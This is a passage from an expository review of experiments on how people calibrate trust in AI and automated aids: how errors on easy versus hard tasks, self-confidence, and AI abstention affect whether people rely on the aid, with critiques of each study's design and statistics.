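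The experiment then tested how participants learned from a single result. They made a prediction about a hard problem, saw whether the agent had solved a different problem from the easiest or hardest tenth, and made the prediction again. As the model implies, seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem raised predictions more than seeing it solve an easy one, by an estimated 13 points or so in the regression. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered predictions only about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one.

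Difficulty also made less difference after failures when the agent was a person, so this pattern isn't specific to machines. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may generalise directly between similar tasks as well as by inferring the agent's ability. Participants always had to predict performance on a hard problem. A failure on another hard problem was more similar to it, which could have offset some of the extra damage from failing an easy one.

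### Giving an AI everything or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux's second experiment tested whether experience soon corrects mistaken beliefs about difficulty. Participants had 60 chances to learn, each time sending a problem to a person or to the AI and seeing whether their choice succeeded. Each problem was either blue, meaning easy for people, or green, meaning hard for them. People solved 78% of blue problems and 23% of green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants chose who would handle ten more problems of each colour.

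The best policy is to give the AI only the green problems, which yields 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average. Giving it every problem yields 13.2, and giving people every problem yields 10.1.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully will never settle on the best policy. If the AI beats people on green problems, that person concludes that it has more ability than people and must also beat them on blue problems. If the AI seems worse than people on one colour, the person stops using it for both, and then sees nothing that could change their mind.

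Dreyfuss and Raux varied projection by changing how they presented the AI. Some participants met "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its sample answers. Others dealt with a "black box", described without any reference to humans. Full adoption, which was over-adoption here, fell from 34% with Morgan to 15% with the black box (p = .016). The share choosing the best policy rose from 55% to 73% (p = .046).

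The 55% is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the theory, because even with Morgan, most participants split the work in the way that full projection rules out. Either they projected only partly, or seeing 60 results was enough to correct their projection.

These figures also come from only 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 showed the drop in full adoption but no rise in the share choosing the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that participants had misjudged which colour was harder, so for the second sample they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". They had preregistered the drop in over-adoption and found it in both samples, so it is better supported than the improvement in decisions.

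The black box also lowered participants' expectations of the AI, which could have reduced over-adoption on its own. But the difference in full adoption remained when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for those expectations. Participants' estimates for easy and hard problems were also less closely related with the black box, as they would be if projection were weaker.

### Mistakes that no person would make

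The third experiment was about Dewey, a chatbot that advises parents on the website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked. When it goes wrong, it gives a good answer to a different question. Dreyfuss and Raux searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which two users asked the same thing and got equally useless replies, but one reply was a more understandable mistake than the other. For instance, a parent who asked which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat or on the best brand of baby food.

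Other parents rated how reasonable each mistake was by estimating the chance that a reasonable human would misunderstand the question in the same way. Dreyfuss and Raux kept the two halves of each pair apart during these ratings to avoid contrast effects. Reasonableness here corresponds to difficulty in the maths experiments, because a person who confuses a car seat with baby food has failed at something very easy.

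Then 905 current or expecting parents read three helpful chatbot replies followed by two useless ones, which were either reasonable mistakes or less reasonable ones. Expected accuracy fell 80% more after the less reasonable mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and trust fell 75% more. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who saw reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw less reasonable ones (p = .005). Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot, but these were only about 15 and 6 people.

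Dreyfuss and Raux treat unreasonable mistakes as a poor guide to Dewey's quality, since its answers are mostly very useful. That is reasonable for Dewey, but the participants knew almost nothing about it. Chatbots that answer a question about car seats with baby food may well be worse on average than the others a parent might come across, and the experiment did not test whether they are. Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether projection is an error. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each kind of task separately would hold fewer false beliefs but would learn more slowly.

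### An experiment that found little effect

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to lower what people would pay for a tool. In their preregistered experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool try to produce ten diagrams from written prompts. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them $0.50 for each correct one. A random price determined whether their bid was high enough and what they paid, so their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

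More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed tasks had much less effect. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard ones (p = .16), and seeing several errors instead of one did not widen the gap.

One test by Anthis and colleagues seems to favour the ability model, but the prediction it tested would hold even if difficulty had no effect. They predicted that easy errors would be at least as bad as hard ones, within a margin of 5 cents, even when there were two more hard errors. This held when they compared three easy errors with five hard ones, but two additional errors cost only 2 or 3 cents, which is within the margin.

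The main result is not strong evidence against an effect either. Anthis and colleagues chose a sample size that could reliably detect a difference of about 5 cents. The standard error was about 1 cent, so easy errors might have cost the same as hard ones, or they might have cost 3 cents more, which is about the cost of two additional errors.

### Why the experiments disagree

Bids may not be a sensitive enough measure. Someone who expected the tool to keep making errors at the rate they had seen, and who did not mind risk, would bid 45 cents after seeing one error in ten and 25 cents after seeing five. Actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. If a large change in the error rate moved bids so little, a change in which tasks the tool failed would probably move them less. Success also depended on the participant's own prompt, so a low bid could reflect modesty about that prompt.

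Easy errors did shift participants' stated opinions. Anthis and colleagues asked them before and after the experiment how useful they expected AI to be, and easy errors affected their answers more negatively than hard ones (p = .036, one-sided). Papenmeier and colleagues had likewise found in 2022 that people thought a model less accurate when it erred on tasks described as easy. But whether a study measured opinions or behaviour can't be the whole explanation, because easy errors also changed behaviour in the target-detection experiments, and unreasonable errors changed how people behaved with the parenting chatbot.

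The "hard" diagrams may not have been hard in the sense the ability model requires. A diagram with seven boxes and a fork takes longer to draw than a row of three boxes, but most people could draw both, whereas most people can't solve hard maths problems. Suppose strong tools get 95% of simple diagrams right and weak tools 70%, as in the worked example, but the figures for complex diagrams are 90% and 60%. A failure on a simple diagram still reduces the belief that the tool is strong to 14%, and a failure on a complex one now reduces it to 20%. The gap is 6 points, compared with 19 in the original example.

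Participants in the diagram experiment also saw ten results, arranged roughly from simplest to most complex or the reverse, with the errors bunched at one end, which made the pattern easy to spot. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams but handled complex ones could stop assuming it had a single level of ability, and bid low on simple diagrams and high on complex ones. Averaging the bids over all the diagrams would hide this difference. Participants in the maths experiment saw only one result before revising their prediction, so they had little to rely on except their assumptions about difficulty.

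Familiarity with AI could also matter. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found that participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while those who followed the subject more closely did not. Dreyfuss and Raux ran their prediction experiment in December 2023, when fewer people had heard that a chatbot could pass a business exam but miscount the letters in "strawberry". Projection may be fading as such stories spread, but a result from one subgroup in one condition is weak evidence of a trend.

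The most plausible reading is that errors on easy tasks damage trust more than other errors when people have little else to judge the system by, and that this extra damage shrinks once they can see what the system does well and badly. Madhavan and colleagues recommended telling operators about an aid's specific limitations, so that they can judge its accuracy against their own. That advice also fits the later results.

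### Contrast as an inference about difficulty

The ability model offers another explanation of the contrast effect in the memory test, where the aid's successes raised trust more when the participant had been wrong. Users seldom know what share of people would fail an item, but after feedback they know whether they failed it themselves. Their own failure is evidence that the item was hard, and success on a hard item deserves more credit, whether or not they compare the aid with themselves.

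Suppose an aid is equally likely to be the strong or the weak agent from the worked example. Half of the items are easy and half are hard, and the user gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. An item the user got wrong then has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, chance of being hard, compared with 36% for an item the user got right. If the aid's errors are unrelated to the user's at a given level of difficulty, a success by the aid should raise the belief that it is strong from 50% to 70% when the user was wrong, but only to 61% when the user was right.

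By the same reasoning, when the aid fails, the belief should fall to 27% if the user was right and to 32% if the user was wrong. This 5-point gap is smaller than the 9-point gap after successes. The memory test also found a clear difference after successes and a doubtful one after failures, so a participant with no bias could have produced roughly the pattern in the data.

However, the extra credit is correct only if items that are hard for people are also hard for the aid. The next table makes three different assumptions about whether they are, and gives the correct belief after a success under each. In the "unrelated" row, a strong aid passes 77.5% of all items and a weak one 45%. The "reversed" row swaps each aid's success rates on easy and hard items.

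| Human and machine difficulty | Belief that the aid is strong if the user was right | Belief that the aid is strong if the user was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 61% | 70% |
| Unrelated | 63% | 63% |
| Reversed | 66% | 59% |

If an item's difficulty for the user is unrelated to its difficulty for the aid, the user's own answer is irrelevant to judging the aid. If items that are hard for the user tend to be easy for the aid, a correct answer from the aid deserves less credit when the user was wrong than when the user was right, because the user's error suggests that the item was easy for the aid.

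If the experimenters in the memory test assigned the aid's errors to pictures regardless of how memorable they were, the participants' situation was the one in the middle row, and they were wrong to give the aid extra credit. But they believed the aid was an image recognition algorithm, and nobody had told them what kinds of pictures such an algorithm tends to get wrong.

Varying the viewing time, as suggested earlier, would separate this inference from true contrast only if participants knew which pictures they had seen briefly. They could then blame a failure on the short viewing rather than the picture. If their extra trust in the aid disappeared on those pictures, it had come from an inference about difficulty.

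### How closely human and machine difficulty match in late 2026

The kinds of task that are hardest for people can be the easiest for current AI models, and vice versa. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They also had four people attempt each of 315 candidate prompts. People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic prompts (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%). The models did best on the mathematical prompts (98%) and worst on the visual ones (83%).

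The reversal also appears across 19 narrower categories, where the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

The selection of prompts exaggerates this reversal, which at face value puts users in the bottom row of the table. Kelly and colleagues accepted a prompt only if it looked easy for people and at least one of five models had failed it. That removes most tasks that are easy for both people and models or hard for both, which are the tasks that would make the correlation positive.

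A milder version of the reversal appears in tasks that researchers did not select this way. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on the small chores that economists use in experiments to make participants work for their money. The models averaged 100% on addition, which economists regard as demanding, but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid, which economists regard as less demanding.

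Human and AI difficulty match more closely in software. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but the relationship is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Failing a 3-minute task therefore reflects hardly any worse on a system than failing a 30-minute one, but succeeding at a 5-hour task is much more impressive than succeeding at either.

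In general computer use, a task's difficulty for people partly predicts its difficulty for AI agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, graded tasks by how long a skilled person would need. By this measure, 76% of the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for the agents, as were 57% of the medium tasks and 44% of the easy ones. Agents thus fail fairly often on easy tasks, and such a failure is weaker evidence about an agent's ability than it would be about a person's.

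The memory test compared items within one kind of task, where the correlation between what people and models find hard is usually positive but weak. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that process images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six tasks, from vocabulary to mental rotation. Tasks that were harder for the children tended to be harder for the models, especially the more capable ones. Within a task, the correlations between children's and models' results on individual items were mostly positive but small. For instance, children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions.

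*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used results from 10,000 human solvers per puzzle in the *New York Times* word game Spelling Bee. It found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between how hard words were for people and how often models missed them. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found weaker links between human and model difficulty on six standard tests, using results from thousands of older, openly available models. But they measured human difficulty by proxies such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps, so the true match could be closer.

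Better models may not be more predictable in this respect. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, the order of difficulty for the more capable models was closer to the order for humans. But *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that the match between human difficulty and the predicted difficulty for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, weakened when the model did more reasoning before answering.

Users who keep to one kind of task therefore fall between the first two rows of the table. If the aid gets an item right that they got wrong, it deserves a little extra credit, but less than a person would. Extending the inference to another kind of task is riskier. Catching a user's mistake in algebra is very little evidence that a model can count the people in a photograph.

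Errors on easy tasks can still help to tell a good model from a bad one. On the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.2% of single attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed 31.3%. If someone thought they were equally likely to be using either model, a single failure should lower their estimate of the chance that it was Astra from 50% to 7%. But most people know which model they are using, so they learn much less from one failure. Among the 12 best models, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failure on three close variants of it, so one failure is an even poorer guide to how a model will do on tasks that people find hard.

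## Using the aid or doing the task oneself

In 1994, Lee and Moray proposed that people decide whether to use automation by comparing their trust in it with their self-confidence. If their trust is higher, they use the automation; otherwise, they work manually.

This way of choosing is sensible only if people rate the aid and themselves by the same standard. Someone who thinks 70 is a high mark for a machine but a modest one for herself may prefer the machine even when she rates both at 70.

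### The pasteurisation plant

The evidence for the rule came from a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, introduced faults into the plant, had operators rate their trust and self-confidence, and recorded when they used the controllers and when they worked by hand. In the second of his four experiments, a statistical model based on those ratings accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in controller use. The third experiment, with different faults, replicated the result.

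Those figures overstate how well the gap between trust and self-confidence predicts use, because the model also included each operator's past use of automatic control and a personal bias for each operator. People tend to carry on with what they are doing, so past use would probably have predicted a good deal without any ratings.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, later turned the rule into a simulation of the operator's mind. Trust and self-confidence both run on a scale of roughly 0 to 1 and change at each step:

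trust = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × perceived capability of the automation + noise

self-confidence = (1 − s) × previous self-confidence + s × perceived manual capability + noise

preference = trust − self-confidence

The value of s sets how quickly new impressions replace old ones, and Gao and Lee used 0.5. Their operator switches modes only when the preference passes a threshold, which they set at 0.27 in either direction, and not as soon as it changes sign. An operator with a trust of 0.7 and a self-confidence of 0.6 therefore stays in whichever mode is already on, so two people with the same trust and self-confidence can be using different modes.

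Gao and Lee compared the simulation with data that Katrina See had collected from 24 people in 2002. See's participants ran a simulated orange juice plant in four-minute trials, while faults disrupted either the automation or manual control. Participants usually spent a whole trial in one mode, and the threshold reproduces this. The simulation accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how they divided their time, although Gao and Lee had chosen some of its settings to fit the same data.

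In the simulation, the chance of using automatic control follows a steep S-shaped curve:

chance of use = 100 / (1 + e^(−5.13 × (trust − self-confidence + 0.09)))

The chance that a person uses the aid is 88% when trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.3, 61% when the two are equal, and 25% when self-confidence exceeds trust by 0.3. Earlier experiments with real operators produced a curve of the same general shape.

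The curve gives a rough idea of how much a contrast effect could matter in practice. If it also held for the 100-point trust slider, a shift of 3 to 6 points in trust, about the size estimated from the memory test, would change the chance of use by at most 4 to 8 percentage points. The change would be largest for users who are close to undecided and very small for those who are much more confident in themselves than in the aid.

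### Sticking with one mode

The 61% at a tie reflects a bias towards automation, and See's trials all began in automatic mode. Operators in another experiment favoured manual control. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances affected their ability to run the plant by hand. They continued manually even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual when faults made automatic control impossible.

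In 2003, de Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis studied the same choice in route planning, where people could plan a route themselves or leave it to an automatic planner. They examined how errors in each mode affected trust, self-confidence and the choice between modes, and found a general bias towards trusting one's own ability. So people don't all switch modes at the same fixed point. The bias probably depends on the task, the mode people start in and the person.

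Someone who stops using an aid may also stop learning about it. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can watch at any time, such as a radar display, from automation they can judge only by using it, such as the sorting function of a photocopier. In their simulation, operators who could watch the automation while working by hand were more likely to return to it after a fault cleared. Many who couldn't watch it stayed with manual control even though the automation was again better.

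This trap resembles the one in Dreyfuss and Raux's second experiment, where people who abandoned the AI saw no more of its results. It can also magnify small differences in trust between users. Lee and See point out that a slightly more trusting operator may switch the automation on, see it work and come to trust it more, while a slightly less trusting one never switches it on and so never sees it work.

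### Why people leave a better aid unused

In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues tested a closely related rule on nearly 275 students. They studied an aid's perceived utility, which is how reliable people think it is compared with themselves. In three experiments on a visual detection task, the students tended to rely on themselves. They said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to disuse the automated ones.

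The students seem to have expected automation to be nearly perfect. An aid that makes a few errors looks bad beside that expectation, even if it is better than its user. This is a contrast effect too, but here people compare the aid with what they had imagined it would be.

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) followed this up in *The role of trust in automation reliance* with three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when that trust was unwarranted.

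Other work suggests that people tolerate errors they can anticipate. Lee and See describe experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant fault. In another experiment they describe, people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

Telling people how their own performance compares with the aid's should help in principle, because it corrects both sides of the comparison. But feedback after every trial also draws attention to each of the aid's mistakes. The Beta model from the section on trust adjustments shows how this could backfire. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and its user 80%, and that each failure by the aid counts for 50 points against it while each success earns it 20. Trust in the aid settles at

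(0.9 × 20) / (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50) = 0.78

If the user judges her own record evenly, she puts herself at 80 and works manually, although the aid makes half as many errors as she does. Totals for the whole session, without the individual errors, would leave her comparing 90 with 80. An explanation of the errors could also be enough. If it reduced the weight of each failure from 50 to 40, trust would settle at 82 and she would use the aid. (People who overrate their own ability would need more persuading.)

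### Learning the task before meeting the aid

If people compare an aid with themselves, practising a task without the aid might make them less willing to adopt it later. Yuviler-Gavish and Naseraldin (2020), in *An experience-based contrast effect when relying on a decision aid*, tested this "hands-on" effect on 73 engineering students, in the first of two experiments. (The other was about moving from a hard algorithm to an easy one.)

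Each student played a beer retailer for two sessions of 30 simulated days. Deliveries took four days, and the students paid for both leftover stock and orders they could not fill. Yuviler-Gavish and Naseraldin gave 27 of them an ordering algorithm before the first session and 26 of them the same algorithm before the second, while the remaining 20 never got it. The algorithm had two steps, and students had to work through them with pencil, paper and a calculator:

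tomorrow's forecast = 0.9 × today's demand + 0.1 × today's forecast

order = today's demand + 4 × (tomorrow's forecast − today's forecast)

Both results were rounded up. For example, if today's forecast is 10 and demand is 11, tomorrow's forecast is 11 and the student should order 15.

In the second session, orders differed from the algorithm's by an average of 4.2 units among students who had received the algorithm early, 8.5 among those who had received it late and 14.0 among those who had never received it. The early group was significantly closer to the algorithm than the group that never received it (p = .01), but the late group was not (p = .21). Yuviler-Gavish and Naseraldin conclude that hands-on experience reduced reliance.

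That conclusion doesn't follow, because it depends on the difference between early and late aid, which was not significant (p = .3). The difference had a Cohen's d of about 0.4. Groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is nearly 0.8, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret. By the second session, the early group had already worked with the algorithm for 30 simulated days, and this practice may have led them to follow it more closely. A better comparison would be with students who spent the first session on an unrelated game and then received the algorithm at the same time as the late group.

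Deviation from the algorithm is also an imperfect measure of disuse. Following it exactly would have cost 32.6 a day, and both groups that received it had lower average costs, so some students may have departed from its advice because they had found something better. The late group also varied far more than the early one (standard deviations of 14.1 and 2.7), which suggests that a few students ignored the algorithm while most stayed fairly close to it.

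Yuviler-Gavish and Naseraldin didn't measure trust or self-confidence, so the students may simply have disliked the arithmetic. In an earlier study by the same researchers, prior experience with the task did not reduce reliance on a simpler algorithm. This makes effort a plausible part of the explanation, and it suggests an amendment to Lee and Moray's rule:

use the aid if trust − self-confidence > cost of using it

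The effort of using the aid has to be measured in the same units as the two ratings. A student who thinks the algorithm is slightly better than her own judgement may still decide that using it isn't worth doing two calculations a day.

### Asking a language model for advice

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 American adults planned four events, including a staff retreat and a camping trip. Before planning each one, they rated their confidence in themselves and in generative AI from 1 to 7. They could then click a button to see a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance, and use as much of it as they liked.

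Participants asked for advice on 81% of the events. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about 5, and the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about 5. The two ratings did not interact (p = .524), so self-confidence made a similar difference whether or not people thought highly of the AI.

This is close to what Lee and Moray's rule predicts. If only the difference between the two ratings matters, the ratings should have equal and opposite effects on the log-odds of asking, with no interaction. But the effects are equal per standard deviation and not necessarily per point on the rating scale, so the match is weaker than it appears. Colombatto and colleagues also measured confidence instead of manipulating it, so something else about confident planners could explain their behaviour.

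The same pattern appeared in how participants used the advice. Those who were more confident in themselves wrote plans less similar to the AI's, while those who were more confident in the AI wrote more similar ones, again with no significant interaction between the two kinds of confidence. Of the plans by participants who asked for advice, 53% were more than 80% similar to the AI's text, on a measure that compares the two texts as a whole.

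Self-confidence is a weaker reason to refuse to look at advice than to refuse to hand over control. An operator who switches on an automatic controller gives up manual control, but a planner can read the AI's suggestions and ignore them. In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Those who received it covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, and the others covered 43.5%.

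The researchers had deleted three important steps from the AI's advice. People who saw the incomplete advice included 17.9% of the deleted steps in their plans, compared with 24.7% for people who worked alone. The advice made plans more complete overall but seems to have discouraged people from thinking about what it had left out. A user can decide whether to consult an AI by comparing her trust in it with her confidence in herself, but she still has to check its answer.

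### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

People who consider themselves experts are less likely to take an AI's advice, but this may depend on how the AI offers it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that sometimes withholds advice. In their preregistered experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. They chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds, but never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

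For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions. The instructions had told this group that the AI would make recommendations when it judged its input would help. The other group got advice every time. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and Wolczynski and colleagues counted how often participants switched to the option the AI recommended.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
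|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

"Experts" here means participants in the top 30% for self-rated financial skill, whatever their qualifications. When the AI always advised, they accepted its recommendations about half as often as other participants, which fits Lee and Moray's rule. Abstention reduced the gap in acceptance from 35 percentage points to 15, and its effect differed significantly between the groups (p = .016). Acceptance among the other participants fell, but not significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that abstention makes less confident users less willing to accept advice.

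Acceptance did not rise in both rows, which suggests that abstention did not simply raise everyone's trust. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the mental effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's advice with one's own judgement. Confident users have more disagreements to settle, so they gain more when the AI abstains. Under the amended rule, abstention would reduce the effort of using the AI mainly for people who tend to disagree with it.

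The design allows a simpler explanation. Each decision had two equally good options. On the two decisions where the AI abstained for one group, it recommended that participants in the other group switch to a good option, even if they had already chosen the other good one. Self-rated experts in the group that always got advice may have become less receptive because the AI had contradicted them for no good reason. A third group in which the AI confirmed good choices on those two decisions would show whether abstention itself helps.

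Accepting more advice did not always improve decisions either. On the last two decisions, participants who had picked one of the good options saw a recommendation for the other, so they gained nothing by switching. However, Wolczynski and colleagues report exploratory evidence that abstention increased acceptance where the advice would have improved the decision, and that it made self-rated experts more accurate.

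### Does self-confidence already lower trust?

Lee and Moray's rule treats trust and self-confidence as separate inputs. Gao and Lee's equations do the same: trust follows the perceived capability of the automation, self-confidence follows the perceived capability of the user, and neither affects the other directly. If people judge aids by contrast with themselves, however, self-confidence should lower trust before any subtraction takes place. Putting self-confidence into the contrast formula from the first section gives

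trust = quality − k × (self-confidence − neutral point)

trust − self-confidence = quality + k × neutral point − (1 + k) × self-confidence

With a contrast effect, a rise in the user's self-confidence reduces the difference (trust minus self-confidence) directly and also by lowering trust in the aid. Suppose something raises self-confidence by 10 points without affecting the aid. If the inputs are separate, trust stays the same and the difference falls by 10. If k is 0.1 to 0.2, as the memory test suggests, trust falls by 1 to 2 points and the difference falls by 11 to 12.

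Both views therefore predict that confident people will rely less on aids, and to almost the same extent, so studies of reliance can't easily distinguish between them. This includes the advice-taking study, where the lack of an interaction shows only that the two ratings have separate effects on behaviour. Self-confidence could still affect confidence in the AI.

The double counting would also make little difference to most decisions. With an aid of quality 80, a neutral point of 70 and a k of 0.2, users whose self-confidence matches their ability would stop using the aid once their ability reached 78.3 instead of 80. Only users between those values would choose wrongly, and they would lose fewer than 2 correct answers per hundred.

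The evidence is mixed on whether trust and self-confidence are independent. Lee and See report that Lee and Moray's 1994 analysis found trust in a controller to be independent of self-confidence. But Lee and See also describe a study of a vehicle navigation aid in which errors lowered trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were confident, than in an unfamiliar one. The larger fall in reliance could happen under either view, since drivers who know the way can navigate without the aid, but the larger fall in trust is harder to explain if self-confidence does not affect trust.

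The pattern might still have a cause other than contrast. Drivers who know a city may find its routes easy, and errors on easy tasks damage trust more. These drivers may also notice the aid's errors sooner. In another comparison that Lee and See describe, students were more confident than pilots, distrusted automation more and were less inclined to use it. The researcher attributed this to the pilots' greater familiarity with automation, although it also looks like contrast.

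Trust and self-confidence can also move in opposite directions without affecting each other. In See's data, self-confidence rose markedly when operators took over from faulty automation, perhaps because their own performance looked better compared with that of a failing machine. Gao and Lee reproduced the rise without that comparison by assuming that operators learn how well they can run the plant only when they run it themselves.

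The randomised study of AI advice tested the opposite direction, whether the AI affected people's confidence in themselves. Participants who received advice became more confident in the AI, but their average self-confidence after planning was no different from that of people who worked alone. Colombatto and colleagues describe the advice as boosting self-confidence, because later ratings depended less on earlier ones among people who received it. Since the averages did not differ, however, this pattern means that advice raised the ratings of unconfident people and lowered those of confident ones. Nobody told participants how good their plans were, so they had little basis for comparing themselves with the AI.

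A direct test would raise self-confidence in a randomly chosen group, for instance with easier practice questions, and then have everyone watch the same aid make the same errors on a new set. If trust and self-confidence are separate, the more confident group should rely on the aid less but rate it the same as the other group does. If contrast distorts people's view of the aid, the more confident group should also expect it to get fewer of the next hundred cases right.

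Such an experiment would have to be large. If trust ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 2-point difference four times out of five takes about 1,600 people per group. Increasing the gap in self-confidence from 10 points to 30 would raise the expected difference to as much as 6 points, and detecting a 6-point difference would take fewer than 200 people per group.

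## When people overrate their own ability

Someone can follow Lee and Moray's rule, using an aid only when she trusts it more than herself, and still choose badly because she overrates her own accuracy. Suppose she believes she is right 85% of the time but is really right 60% of the time. An aid that is right 75% of the time then seems 10 points less accurate than she is, when it is really 15 points more accurate.

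The table shows 100 two-choice cases, assuming that the aid's errors are unrelated to hers.

| Who is right | What happens | What she expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 64 |
| Only the user | 15 | 21 |
| Only the aid | 30 | 11 |
| Neither | 10 | 4 |

She expects to disagree with the aid in about a third of cases, and to be right in about two thirds of those. They actually disagree in 45 cases, and the aid is right in 30 of them. If she always keeps her own answer, she gets 60 right instead of 75, while believing that rejecting the aid's answers gains her 10 correct ones.

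Most people don't apply the rule so strictly. On Gao and Lee's S-shaped curve, her overestimate lowers her chance of using the aid from 77% to 49%, so she would get about 4 fewer answers right per hundred.

Overestimating her own ability leads a user to the wrong choice about an aid only when the aid's accuracy lies between her real ability and what she believes it to be. Suppose the aid is right more than 70% but less than 80% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time and believes it is 95% should turn the aid down anyway, and someone who is right 50% of the time and believes it is 70% will still use it.

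An inflated self-estimate can also distort her view of the aid. If nobody tells her the right answers, she may judge the aid by how often it agrees with her, which is 55 times in 100. If the aid's accuracy is a, she expects

agreement = 0.85 × a + 0.15 × (1 − a)

Setting this equal to 0.55 gives a = 0.57, so she concludes that the aid is right only 57% of the time. If she had estimated her own accuracy at 60%, the same reasoning would have given her the correct figure of 75%. This 18-point error involves no contrast effect. With k between 0.1 and 0.2, contrast with an inflated self-estimate would lower her trust by only 2.5 to 5 points.

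### Overestimation and unused advice

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) looked for this kind of disuse among 249 people solving logic problems. Participants read a short argument, picked one of four answers to a question about it, saw an AI's recommendation and answered again. They did two sets of six problems, and the AI was right on four in each set. After each set, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct. The researchers subtracted the actual score from this estimate, so a positive result meant overestimation.

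On the first set, 101 participants overestimated their score.

| | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |

Following the AI every time would have taken no effort and scored 67%, 22 points more than the overestimators scored. This looks like a real case of what the worked example describes.

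However, participants estimated their score after taking or refusing the advice, which could produce the pattern on its own. Two people might each get two of the six problems right at first and estimate a final score of four. One accepts good advice on two more problems, scores four and counts as accurate. The other refuses it, scores two and counts as an overestimator. The two think equally well of themselves and differ only in whether they took the advice. Asking participants to estimate their unaided performance before any advice would avoid the problem.

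Six problems are also too few to show who really overestimates. Someone with a 57% chance of getting each problem right, the average accuracy in the study, should estimate a score of three or four. Either estimate would match their actual score only about 29% of the time, so luck would make most such people look like overestimators or underestimators.

He and colleagues also tested a tutorial. Between the two sets, about half the participants did four problems with feedback. After each wrong choice, they read why it was wrong and why another answer was right. The AI was right on two of the four problems. The other participants did the same problems without feedback.

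Among the 87 tutorial participants who had misjudged their first score, the average error in the estimate fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14 (p < .001). He and his colleagues describe the tutorial as highly effective at reducing this error. But they left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, and whose estimates could therefore only get worse. They also didn't compare the improvement with any change among participants who had no tutorial. Some of the improvement would have occurred anyway, because unusually good or bad luck on the first set of problems was unlikely to repeat.

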